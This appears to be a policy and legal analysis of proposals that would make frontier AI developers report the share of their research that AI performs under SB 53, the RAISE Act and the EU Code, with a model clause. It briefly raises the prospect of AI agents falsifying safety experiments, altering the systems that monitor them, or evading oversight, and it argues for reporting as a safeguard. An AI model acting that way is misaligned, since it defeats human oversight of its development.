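The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, and trade secrets count as property. To decide whether a regulation amounts to a taking, courts look at the economic harm, the character of the government's action and the owner's reasonable expectations, which can be decisive in trade secret cases.

They did in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the federal government health, safety and environmental data in order to register its pesticides, and it objected when the government proposed to disclose them. The Supreme Court divided the data by date:

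| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law provided | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 1972 amendments | No promise either way | No |
| Between the 1972 and 1978 amendments | Confidentiality for data marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| After the 1978 amendments | Disclosure of health, safety and environmental data | No |

Monsanto could not reasonably expect secrecy after 1978, because it knew the conditions and submitted the data anyway in exchange for the right to sell pesticides.

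Companies prefer to cite *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which a federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law on cigarette ingredients. The law required tobacco companies to give the state each brand's ingredient list, which the state could publish if that might reduce health risks. The judges gave different reasons, but the lead opinion held that permission to sell a lawful product was not a special benefit that a state could exchange for a company's secrets. Publication would also have destroyed most of the value of recipes that the companies had guarded for decades.

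In the Oregon case, the Ninth Circuit found the drug makers' position much closer to Monsanto's, because they had chosen to sell in a heavily regulated market under a law that warned them of possible disclosure. But they had challenged the law as a whole, so they had to show that every possible disclosure would be a taking. A company that objected to the release of a particular secret might do better.

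An AI developer's best argument would be that its industry has no comparable history of regulation. Congress began regulating drug labels in 1906, whereas SB 53 took effect in 2026. The figure would also describe how a laboratory works rather than the safety of a product, and a company based in San Francisco cannot avoid California as easily as a drug maker can stop selling in Oregon. The state would reply that the company generates a new figure every quarter, already knowing that the law requires its disclosure. A percentage is also much less valuable than a recipe. The state seems to have the stronger argument, at least for a single company-wide number.

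A state would have a weaker case if it changed the rules retroactively. SB 53 and the RAISE Act now keep internal-use summaries confidential, so anything filed under them is in a similar position to Monsanto's data from 1972 to 1978. Suppose New York collected figures in confidence from 2027 and decided in 2029 to publish them. It could probably publish new filings, but releasing the old ones would invite a claim for compensation.

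A taking is lawful if the government pays for it, and the remedy is usually compensation, so a successful claim might cost the state money without ending the reporting. Confidential filing avoids most of the problem, and the state could still publish an industry-wide total.

### Three levels of scrutiny for compelled speech

The First Amendment protects companies from compelled speech as well as censorship, and a required report counts as speech. Whether a challenge succeeds depends largely on how closely a court examines the law.

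Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses. Intermediate scrutiny, which applies to much commercial speech, requires the state to show that the requirement directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary.

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that a state could require disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about the terms of a service, as long as the requirement was reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome.

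The Court limited that test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court held that the lenient test did not apply because the notice was about the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion is a controversial subject. But it added that it was not questioning factual, uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

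*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is the most worrying precedent for a state that wants companies to report more than a number. California had required large social media companies to report whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny because the reports made companies take positions on politically charged categories chosen by the state. A few weeks earlier, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court had applied strict scrutiny to a requirement that online businesses assess in reports whether their services could harm children. Those reports were confidential, so confidentiality by itself does not exempt a reporting law from strict scrutiny.

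### A bare number

The Ninth Circuit upheld the Oregon drug law because it required reports of economic facts about products on sale. The court treated the reports as commercial speech and found that the requirement passed intermediate scrutiny, so it did not need to decide whether the lenient test applied. Even the judge who dissented in part accepted several of the required figures, including prices and sales revenue.

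The share of research done by AI is harder to connect to a product. Few customers choose a chatbot based on whether people or AI ran the experiments behind it, and some of the models doing the research may never go on sale. A developer would argue that the figure is therefore not commercial speech and that strict scrutiny applies.

A ruling of November 9, 2026 weakens that argument. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a divided Ninth Circuit panel considered two California climate laws. One, SB 253, requires companies with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. The panel held that California could probably require figures for a company's own emissions and those from the energy it buys, even though these figures describe operations rather than products. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the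 panel's reasoning that such disclosures "function like product warnings in capital markets".

A state could make a similar argument for AI-performed research. Anthropic reported in a securities filing how much of its code Claude writes, which suggests it thought investors would want to know. But the state would want the figures mainly for safety, and a developer could argue that informing investors was an afterthought. The legislature would do well to hold hearings on both purposes, because the panel in the climate case rejected one of California's three justifications, preventing misleading claims, for lack of evidence.

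The state would also have to show that reporting helps. In the emissions case, according to WilmerHale, the court credited studies that found emissions fell by about 7% to 8% under mandatory reporting. Nobody has comparable evidence that reporting makes AI laboratories safer. In the Oregon case, however, the state did not have to prove that reporting lowered drug prices, because its stated aim was to give buyers better information. A legislature could similarly aim to show officials where people supervise little of the research, so that the officials know which safeguards to examine. That aim is more modest than preventing runaway AI and much easier to defend.

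The choice of measure matters as well. Anthropic's own employees often disagreed about how much of a task AI had done, so a developer could plausibly call such a rating an opinion. A logged quantity, such as computing power, is safer. A state that prefers ratings could reduce the risk by defining each level in terms of observable events, such as whether a person approved the plan before the work began. It should also avoid loaded names. A "recursive self-improvement score" would make a company describe its work in contested terms that the state had chosen, which was part of the problem in *X Corp.*

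The figure should cover only the company's own work. The climate panel found that California probably could not require emissions figures for a company's suppliers and customers, partly because the company would have to rely on other people's data or on estimates. A rule that made AI developers report how much research their customers had automated would have the same weakness.

These precedents bind federal courts in California but not in New York. The appeals court that covers New York has been more favorable to disclosure requirements. In 2001 it applied the lenient test to Vermont's labeling requirement for products containing mercury, although the labels were meant to reduce pollution rather than prevent deception. But those labels described products, so New York would still have to defend requiring a figure about what happens inside a laboratory.

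### A number with a risk narrative

Requiring each company to explain what its figure means, for instance whether the current level of automation makes it more likely that people will lose control of a model, would be much riskier legally than requiring the figure alone. The second climate law, SB 261, required companies to report on their climate-related financial risks, and the panel found the whole law likely unconstitutional. As Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains, the court distinguished figures about past operations from predictions about an uncertain future and value judgements on a politically contested subject. Whether automated research could cause a catastrophe is also uncertain and contested.

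A state could respond that it is asking about the company's own safety practices, not its opinions about AI. The Oregon law required manufacturers to give the factors behind a price increase, and the majority treated these as historical fact. At oral argument, Oregon said that "supply cost increases, research costs, and investor return" would be a sufficient answer. By analogy, a company could list what it counted, which systems it included and what had changed since the last report. That would help readers interpret the number without requiring a forecast from the company.

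Under this distinction, the risk summaries required by existing state laws may be more vulnerable to a compelled-speech challenge than a figure on AI-performed research, which those laws don't require. California could defend its summaries by arguing that each developer describes its own assessment in its own words, and that deaths and property damage are less ideological topics than hate speech. Still, a figure that appeared only as part of a risk assessment could be struck down along with it.

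The appeals court sent the SB 253 case back for a trial judge to decide whether the requirement for supplier and customer figures can be separated from the rest of the law. If it cannot, the valid requirements may be struck down too. A reporting clause would be safer in its own section, with a provision that it survives if a court strikes down other sections.

### A confidential filing

Confidentiality clearly helps with trade secrets, but its effect on the speech claim is less certain. Commercial speech gets less protection partly because it informs buyers and investors, and a figure filed confidentially with the government informs neither. The drug and emissions laws, by contrast, both provided for publication. A developer could argue that a secret filing has no connection to any market, so courts should apply strict scrutiny to the requirement.

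The reply is that a private report to a regulator is barely speech in the ordinary sense. In the Oregon case, the Ninth Circuit discussed two rulings from other appeals courts that upheld reporting requirements, one involving a tax form for reporting large cash payments and the other involving investment managers' quarterly reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Neither court applied strict scrutiny, because the government was collecting information and not making anyone spread a message. The Ninth Circuit found this approach more convincing than presuming that every reporting law needs strict scrutiny, a presumption that could endanger even the financial forms that charities file. But it left the question open because Oregon won either way.

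On that approach, requiring companies to report the number confidentially would probably be the safest design. If a later panel rejects that approach, requiring them to publish it would be safer. A legislature could hedge by having companies publish one overall share and file the breakdown confidentially, though it would then have to defend the publication requirement against a takings claim.

### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

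The closest pending case concerns California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to post high-level summaries of their training data. xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that datasets are valuable because they are not public, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that xAI also raised takings and compelled speech claims.

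In early March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He criticized xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). But he thought the company had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). He found only that it had not met the higher standard for an injunction.

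On appeal, California describes the summaries as "classic commercial speech" that helps consumers choose between models, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute supports the state in *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, arguing that governments need substantial leeway to require accurate information about commercial products. On November 18, xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse Judge Bernal. The court had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

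The court's reasoning will matter more than which side wins. A California win will be very useful for requiring a figure about internal research if the court treats the training data summaries as facts about a company's own operations, as in the emissions case. It will help little if the court rules for California because training data helps people choose a product. A win for xAI might do limited damage, since AB 2013 makes companies post summaries on their own websites and a research figure could instead go privately to a state office. Given Judge Bernal's criticism, a company that objects to reporting its research share will need to show what a rival could do with the number.

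### Federal preemption

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, which is called preemption. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that he considered burdensome. It directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge such laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify the most onerous ones, including any that violate the First Amendment by compelling developers to disclose information. The order put some states' federal broadband money at risk, and told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a federal reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.

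The order cannot override a state law by itself. Only the Constitution, an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorised can do that. The FCC's authority is doubtful because Congress gave it power over communications, not AI research. In 2019 a federal appeals court rejected the FCC's blanket ban on state net neutrality laws, holding that the commission could not override state law in an area it had no power to regulate.

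In April 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. A duty to count research tasks raises no equal protection issue. The department would more likely challenge a reporting law with the First Amendment arguments above, or argue that one state was regulating research across the country.

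The second argument is weak in California because much of the research takes place there. It is stronger against New York if a laboratory does most of its work elsewhere. However, in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California rule on how farmers in other states raise pigs whose meat is sold in California. Rebuilding a pig farm to comply with that rule is a much heavier burden than filing a number every quarter.

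Congress could settle the preemption question, but had not done so by early December 2026. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The main frontier AI bills now in Congress would leave stronger state laws in force, so Congress looks unlikely to override state laws broadly in 2027. A compromise like the one OpenAI has proposed, in which companies accept federal duties in exchange for relief from state ones, seems more plausible.

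The companies' best argument for that compromise is that each state might use a different denominator to calculate the share of research performed by AI, so a company would have to report several shares that nobody could compare. The states can answer that there is no federal figure for their requirements to conflict with, and that overriding those requirements without replacing them would leave officials with no figure.

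SB 53 does not apply "to the extent" that federal law preempts it. The Constitution would produce the same result without the clause, but the wording is useful because a federal law that displaced California's rules on published frameworks might leave the state's requirement for internal-use summaries in force.

States can lower the risk of preemption by using one definition and accepting a copy of any federal filing that contains the same figure. A company could then comply with both governments, which removes the usual argument that the two laws conflict. If Congress barred every state law on frontier AI risk, no drafting would protect the requirement. California or New York might still be able to require the figure in their own AI contracts, because the December 2025 order proposed exempting states' AI purchases from any federal override. That would reach only companies that wanted the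 state's business.

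## Drafting a reporting clause that fits the three instruments

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Frequency | Every three months, or a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or a schedule DIGIT agrees to | When a model goes on sale, then normally every six months for the most capable models |
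| Publicity | Confidential | Confidential, but DIGIT may share it with other government bodies | Full report confidential, with a public summary where necessary |
| Who can add a figure, and how fast | The Legislature, probably with effect from January 2028 | DIGIT, by a rule that could take about a year | The AI Office, through non-binding guidance in six to twelve months |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None under the Code, but €15 million or 3% of turnover under the AI Act |
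| Unreleased models | Covered | Covered if the model is developed or operating partly in New York | Disputed |

Under all three instruments, companies already send a government office a recurring document about the risks of their models, and they choose most of its contents. A reporting clause can be short because it only has to specify what this document must include.

The state laws address a company's internal use as a whole, while the Code addresses one model at a time. New York can create a binding duty soonest. California is the better place for a lasting one, because much of the research happens there and SB 53 clearly covers models that never go on sale. The EU has by far the largest fines, but its guidance would not bind anyone.

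### An illustrative clause

The text below is the author's illustration, and no legislature or agency has proposed it. "The Office" means whichever government body receives the return.

> 1. Within 30 days after each quarter ends, a large frontier developer shall send the Office a return on its research work, whether or not it considers that work a risk.
> 2. Research work means work to design, train, test, monitor or improve the developer's AI models, including safety work. It excludes building products on finished models, and sales, legal and administrative work.
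> 3. A research task is a piece of research work that would take a qualified person at least one day without AI. AI leads a task if a person sets the goal and AI then chooses the steps and produces most of the result. A person's approval does not change who led the task.
> 4. For each month, the developer shall report these totals in the return, with the number and percentage in each group:
>    - (a) code changes: those that AI wrote, and those that no person steered or contributed to;
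>    - (b) research tasks: those that AI led, by category on the Office's list;
>    - (c) decisions to start, stop or enlarge an experiment above a size the Office sets: those where AI proposed the choice and no person changed it;
>    - (d) computing power for research work: the part that ran AI agents.
> 5. The developer shall explain in the return how it counted, what it estimated and which systems it left out.
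> 6. If the method changes, the developer shall recalculate the previous four quarters and show the old and new figures together.
> 7. The developer shall keep the records behind each figure for five years.
> 8. Once a year, an independent evaluator shall check random samples of those records and report to the Office.
> 9. The return is confidential. Each quarter, the developer shall publish the 20-point range that contains the percentage of research tasks AI led.
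> 10. Once a year, the Office may revise its list of tasks or replace an item in paragraph 4.

### Reasons for each part

The definition of research work borrows from Chan and colleagues, who would exclude product builders and business staff from a count of AI researchers. They also note that companies already track research spending for tax purposes, using standard definitions that would help with comparisons. The definition must include safety work because agents that falsify safety experiments are one of the main worries. The clause applies whether or not a model is on sale, so a company's figures would not drop when it launched one.

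A task counts only if it would take a person at least a day, so that trivial jobs do not dominate the count. In the invented month, AI led 100 of 400 tasks. If the laboratory also counted 600 five-minute jobs that agents finished alone, AI's share would rise from 25% to 70%. OpenAI already estimates how long its agents' work would take a person, so such estimates are feasible.

The test for who led a task relies on records, such as a researcher's instructions and the files an agent produced. People will still disagree about what counts as "most of the result", but they should do so less than when they rate a task on a general scale. For decisions about experiments, a company could use the short forms that Chan and colleagues propose. For code, Chan and colleagues cite a standard that the coding tool company Cursor proposed for labelling which parts AI wrote.

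No single total would be enough, so the clause requires four. This follows Chan and colleagues, who argue that their metrics work best in combination because each makes up for another's weaknesses. Computing power is the crudest of the four but the hardest to manipulate. The return requires counts as well as percentages, so that an official could see when a percentage had moved only because agents were splitting their code into smaller changes.

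Filing monthly figures every quarter is a compromise between detail and paperwork. A single average for the second quarter of 2026 would have put Claude's share of Anthropic's research at about 10% and hidden that most of the increase came in one month.

Companies will need to change their methods, and the duty to recalculate keeps old and new figures comparable. Suppose a laboratory reports that AI led 25% of tasks in one quarter and 60% in the next, after it started counting tasks where AI and people contributed equally. If the new method gives 55% for the earlier quarter, the real increase was five points, not 35. The EU Code already has a simpler version of this idea, which requires signatories who update a Model Report to include a log of what changed and why.

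Both state laws require developers to keep, for five years, any information they redact from published documents. An evaluator could use the records to estimate how far a figure is wrong. Suppose an evaluator checks 60 of the 300 tasks that the invented laboratory said people had led, and finds that AI had led six of them. At that rate, AI led about 30 of the 300, so its true share was nearer 32.5% than the reported 25%. With a sample this small, the share could plausibly be from about 29% to 40%, so the Office should ask for a larger sample before accusing anyone of misreporting.

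Samwald and colleagues already require at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant model evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks, so random sampling is not a new burden in principle. The clause could also copy their definition of an "independent external" party, which rules out financial, operational or management dependence on the company.

Publishing a range lets customers and investors see roughly how automated a laboratory is without revealing details that a competitor could use. It also gives the reporting duty some connection to a market, which may help defend the duty if a company challenges it as compelled speech.

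### A sample return

The laboratory would file these figures for the invented month. The number of code changes without human involvement is based on the same assumption as the earlier comparison with Google DeepMind, that people steered 8,000 of the 9,200 changes that AI wrote. The computing figures come from the earlier example of a cap, with the added assumption that no agents worked on safety.

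| Item | Total | Number in the group | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes that AI wrote | 10,000 | 9,200 | 92% |
| Code changes that no person steered or contributed to | 10,000 | 1,200 | 12% |
| Research tasks that AI led | 400 | 100 | 25% |
| Decisions on large experiments that AI proposed and no person changed | 50 | 2 | 4% |
| Computing power that ran research agents | 1,000 units | 50 units | 5% |

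The statement of method might read: "We counted code changes and computing power from logs. Team leaders classified research tasks. We left out two contractors whose records we do not hold." The public would see only that AI led between 20% and 39% of research tasks.

An official reading the full return would probably ask first about the 1,200 code changes made with no human involvement, or 40 a day. If the agents changed charts and test scripts, the number is unremarkable. If they changed parts of the system that monitors them, the Office would want to know who noticed. The return doesn't include that information, but nobody in government would know to ask for it without the return.

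### Inserting the clause in SB 53

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* shows subdivision (d) as a single sentence about summaries. The Legislature could number that sentence (d)(1) and add:

> (2) In addition to the summary under paragraph (1), a large frontier developer shall transmit a research automation return to the Office of Emergency Services within 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter.

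The rest of the clause would follow as further paragraphs. The return is better kept separate from the summary, because the developer's freedom to choose another schedule would then apply only to the summary. Also, because SB 53's provisions are severable, a court that struck down the risk summaries could leave the return in place.

The penalty section would need little change, since it already covers any "compliant document" that the chapter requires a developer to send. But the ban on misleading statements covers statements about catastrophic risk and a developer's framework, and a company could argue that a figure for the percentage of code written by AI is about neither. The amendment should therefore prohibit materially false figures in a return, with the existing exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

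Section 22757.13 exempts reports of catastrophic risk assessments from the public records law, but the exemption might not cover a return that a company must file whether or not it sees a risk. To keep returns confidential, the Legislature would have to add them to the exemption and justify doing so, because California's constitution requires findings when a law limits public access to official records. Section 6 of the act, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), contains such findings for the existing filings, on the ground that disclosure could threaten public safety. Protecting trade secrets would be a more natural reason for the return.

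Finally, the Office of Emergency Services would need express power to set the list of tasks and define a "large" experiment, and money for staff to read the returns.

### Inserting it in a New York rule

In New York, DIGIT could write the rule itself:

> Each summary under section 1422(2) shall include a research automation return for the frontier models covered by section 1425, so that the Office can assess the risk that those models evade their developer's oversight.

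The reference to evading oversight ties the figure to a risk the Act already covers, which would help the rule survive a challenge to DIGIT's authority. Putting the return inside the summary also avoids a new filing and makes it easier to claim that the summary's confidentiality covers the return.

The reference to section 1425, which limits the Act's scope, is necessary, but it would let a laboratory leave out research by a model that it uses only in San Francisco. If that model led 60 of the invented laboratory's 100 AI-led tasks, the New York return would show 10% instead of 25%. The laboratory would at least have to disclose in its statement of method that it had left a model out.

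DIGIT should drop the public range and the independent evaluator from the clause. The public range would be harder to defend in court than a confidential filing, and DIGIT could instead describe the general trend across companies in its yearly report. The independent evaluator should go because the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no provision on audits. DIGIT could check samples itself and charge developers for the cost under section 1428 of the Act. But it would need the companies' cooperation to see the records, and a company that refused might well win in court.

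### Inserting it in an EU Model Report

The AI Office could add the return to the Code through guidance on the measure that already asks how a company uses its model to develop others:

> When describing a model's use under Measure 7.1(2), Signatories should attach a research automation return covering the past six months and show the model's share of each figure.

A company with three models would attach the same company-wide return to each report and add a column for the model that report covers. The AI Office could then see the total without adding up figures from separate documents. The return would cover six months instead of three, and the company would keep its records for ten years after the model went on sale, as the Code already requires for other documentation. Publishing the range would be optional.

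Six months is a long time to wait if automation is rising quickly, but the Code provides for earlier updates. Under Measure 7.2, a Model Report must give the foreseeable conditions under which the company's reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. A company could write that it considers the risk of losing control acceptable only while people lead at least half of its research tasks. If AI's share then passed 50%, that would be a reason under Measure 7.6 to update the report early. A material change in a model's use is another possible reason under the same measure. Either reason applies only if the company believes the change has seriously undermined its original justification.

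The list of tasks should stay in guidance, not in the Code. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's AI Act website, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter recommended reviewing the Code about every two years, with guidance from the AI Office in between. At the pace Claude took over Anthropic's research in 2026, a definition fixed for two years would probably be out of date before the first review.

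### Will companies shape their work to the figure?

A company is tempted to manage any number that matters to its reputation. To move its public range down from 20–39% to 0–19%, the invented laboratory would have to reclassify 21 of its 100 AI-led tasks as human-led. An evaluator who checked a random 60 of the 321 tasks then listed as human-led would have only about a 1% chance of missing all 21. The evaluator might attribute the errors to carelessness, but the laboratory would still have to correct the figure.

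A laboratory could also change the work to look less automated, for example by making researchers choose every step of a task that an agent could plan alone. That would be wasteful, but it would also involve more people in the work, which is an acceptable outcome for a rule about oversight. Other companies may prefer to look highly automated to impress investors. Neither kind of company would gain much, because the clause attaches no consequence to a high or low share. This objection would become much stronger if a legislature later used the same figure for a cap.

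### Token human sign-off

Under paragraph 3, approval alone doesn't lower the share of tasks that AI leads. But a researcher could lower the count of code changes that no person steered or contributed to by typing "looks good, continue" partway through each job. All 1,200 of those changes would then count as supervised.

An evaluator could catch the crudest version by comparing the number of changes with the time people had. If 50 engineers each spent two hours a day steering agents over 20 working days, they could give each of the 8,000 steered changes about 15 minutes. If the logs showed that a typical intervention lasted ten seconds, the evaluator could report that the steering was nominal. But a person can keep a file open for 15 minutes without reading it, and logs don't record attention, so this objection still partly holds. The figure for unsupervised changes is best read as a minimum,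 and an official should worry if it falls suddenly while the number of staff stays the same.

### A high share may mean little extra speed

This objection still holds, because the few tasks that people do can limit progress. Chan and colleagues add that the opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Suppose AI leads 396 of 400 tasks and the remaining four hold everything up. When AI takes over those four, its share rises only from 99% to 100%, so an official watching the percentage could miss a sudden, large increase in the speed of research.

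The clause should therefore not claim to measure the pace of AI progress. A government that wants to measure that pace also needs capability tests. The reported figures are still worth having for oversight.

### Definitions that go out of date

Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* criticises the current reliance on faith in the laboratories, but opposes safety standards for automated research for now because its author doubts that policymakers could design good ones. Policymakers might also define a research task badly, though that mistake would do much less harm.

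Ziosi and colleagues describe the wider problem as an evidence dilemma, in which acting early can entrench bad policies and waiting can leave society exposed. Reporting is one of the few policies that help with both risks, since it produces evidence for a later decision. Paragraph 10 lets the Office replace a measure once it stops being informative, and the duty to recalculate preserves the comparison with earlier quarters, provided companies still have the records. On balance, this objection fails, except against a statute that fixes the measures and gives no agency power to change them.

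### What rivals could learn

A competitor would see only a 20-point range once a quarter, and might learn a little when a laboratory moved between ranges. The confidential return is more sensitive, particularly the total for computing power. Chan and colleagues rate data on computing use as highly sensitive because it reveals a company's resources and how productively it uses them. They also note that in 2024 many developers stopped disclosing how much computing they used for initial training.

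That risk is easy to reduce. The sample return gives computing power in arbitrary units, and the Office could allow every company to do the same by setting its first month's figure to 1,000. This would show growth without revealing the number of chips. Returns could still leak, especially where several agencies share them, but that is a reason to handle the full return strictly rather than to drop it.

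### Can a small state office use the returns?

If six companies filed, the Office would receive 24 returns a year. Each return would contain five percentages for each of three months, making 360 percentages a year before the breakdown by category. One analyst with a spreadsheet could keep track of them. Deciding whether 1,200 unsupervised code changes are dangerous is much harder and takes someone who understands how a laboratory works.

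New York can charge developers for that expertise. California's disaster agency cannot under SB 53, so the objection still applies there until the Legislature funds it. Ziosi and colleagues also write that California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem, which would have to supply the independent evaluators.

Even a well-staffed office would get the information late. If returns are due 30 days after a quarter ends, officials might not learn until July 30 about a change that began on April 1. Anthropic's figures for 2026 show how much can change in that time. The Office could ask for a notice within ten days whenever the share of tasks led by AI rises by ten percentage points in a month, though this would produce some false alarms. Without such a notice, the Office could use the return to decide what to inspect next, but not to stop a laboratory in the middle of a rapid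 change.
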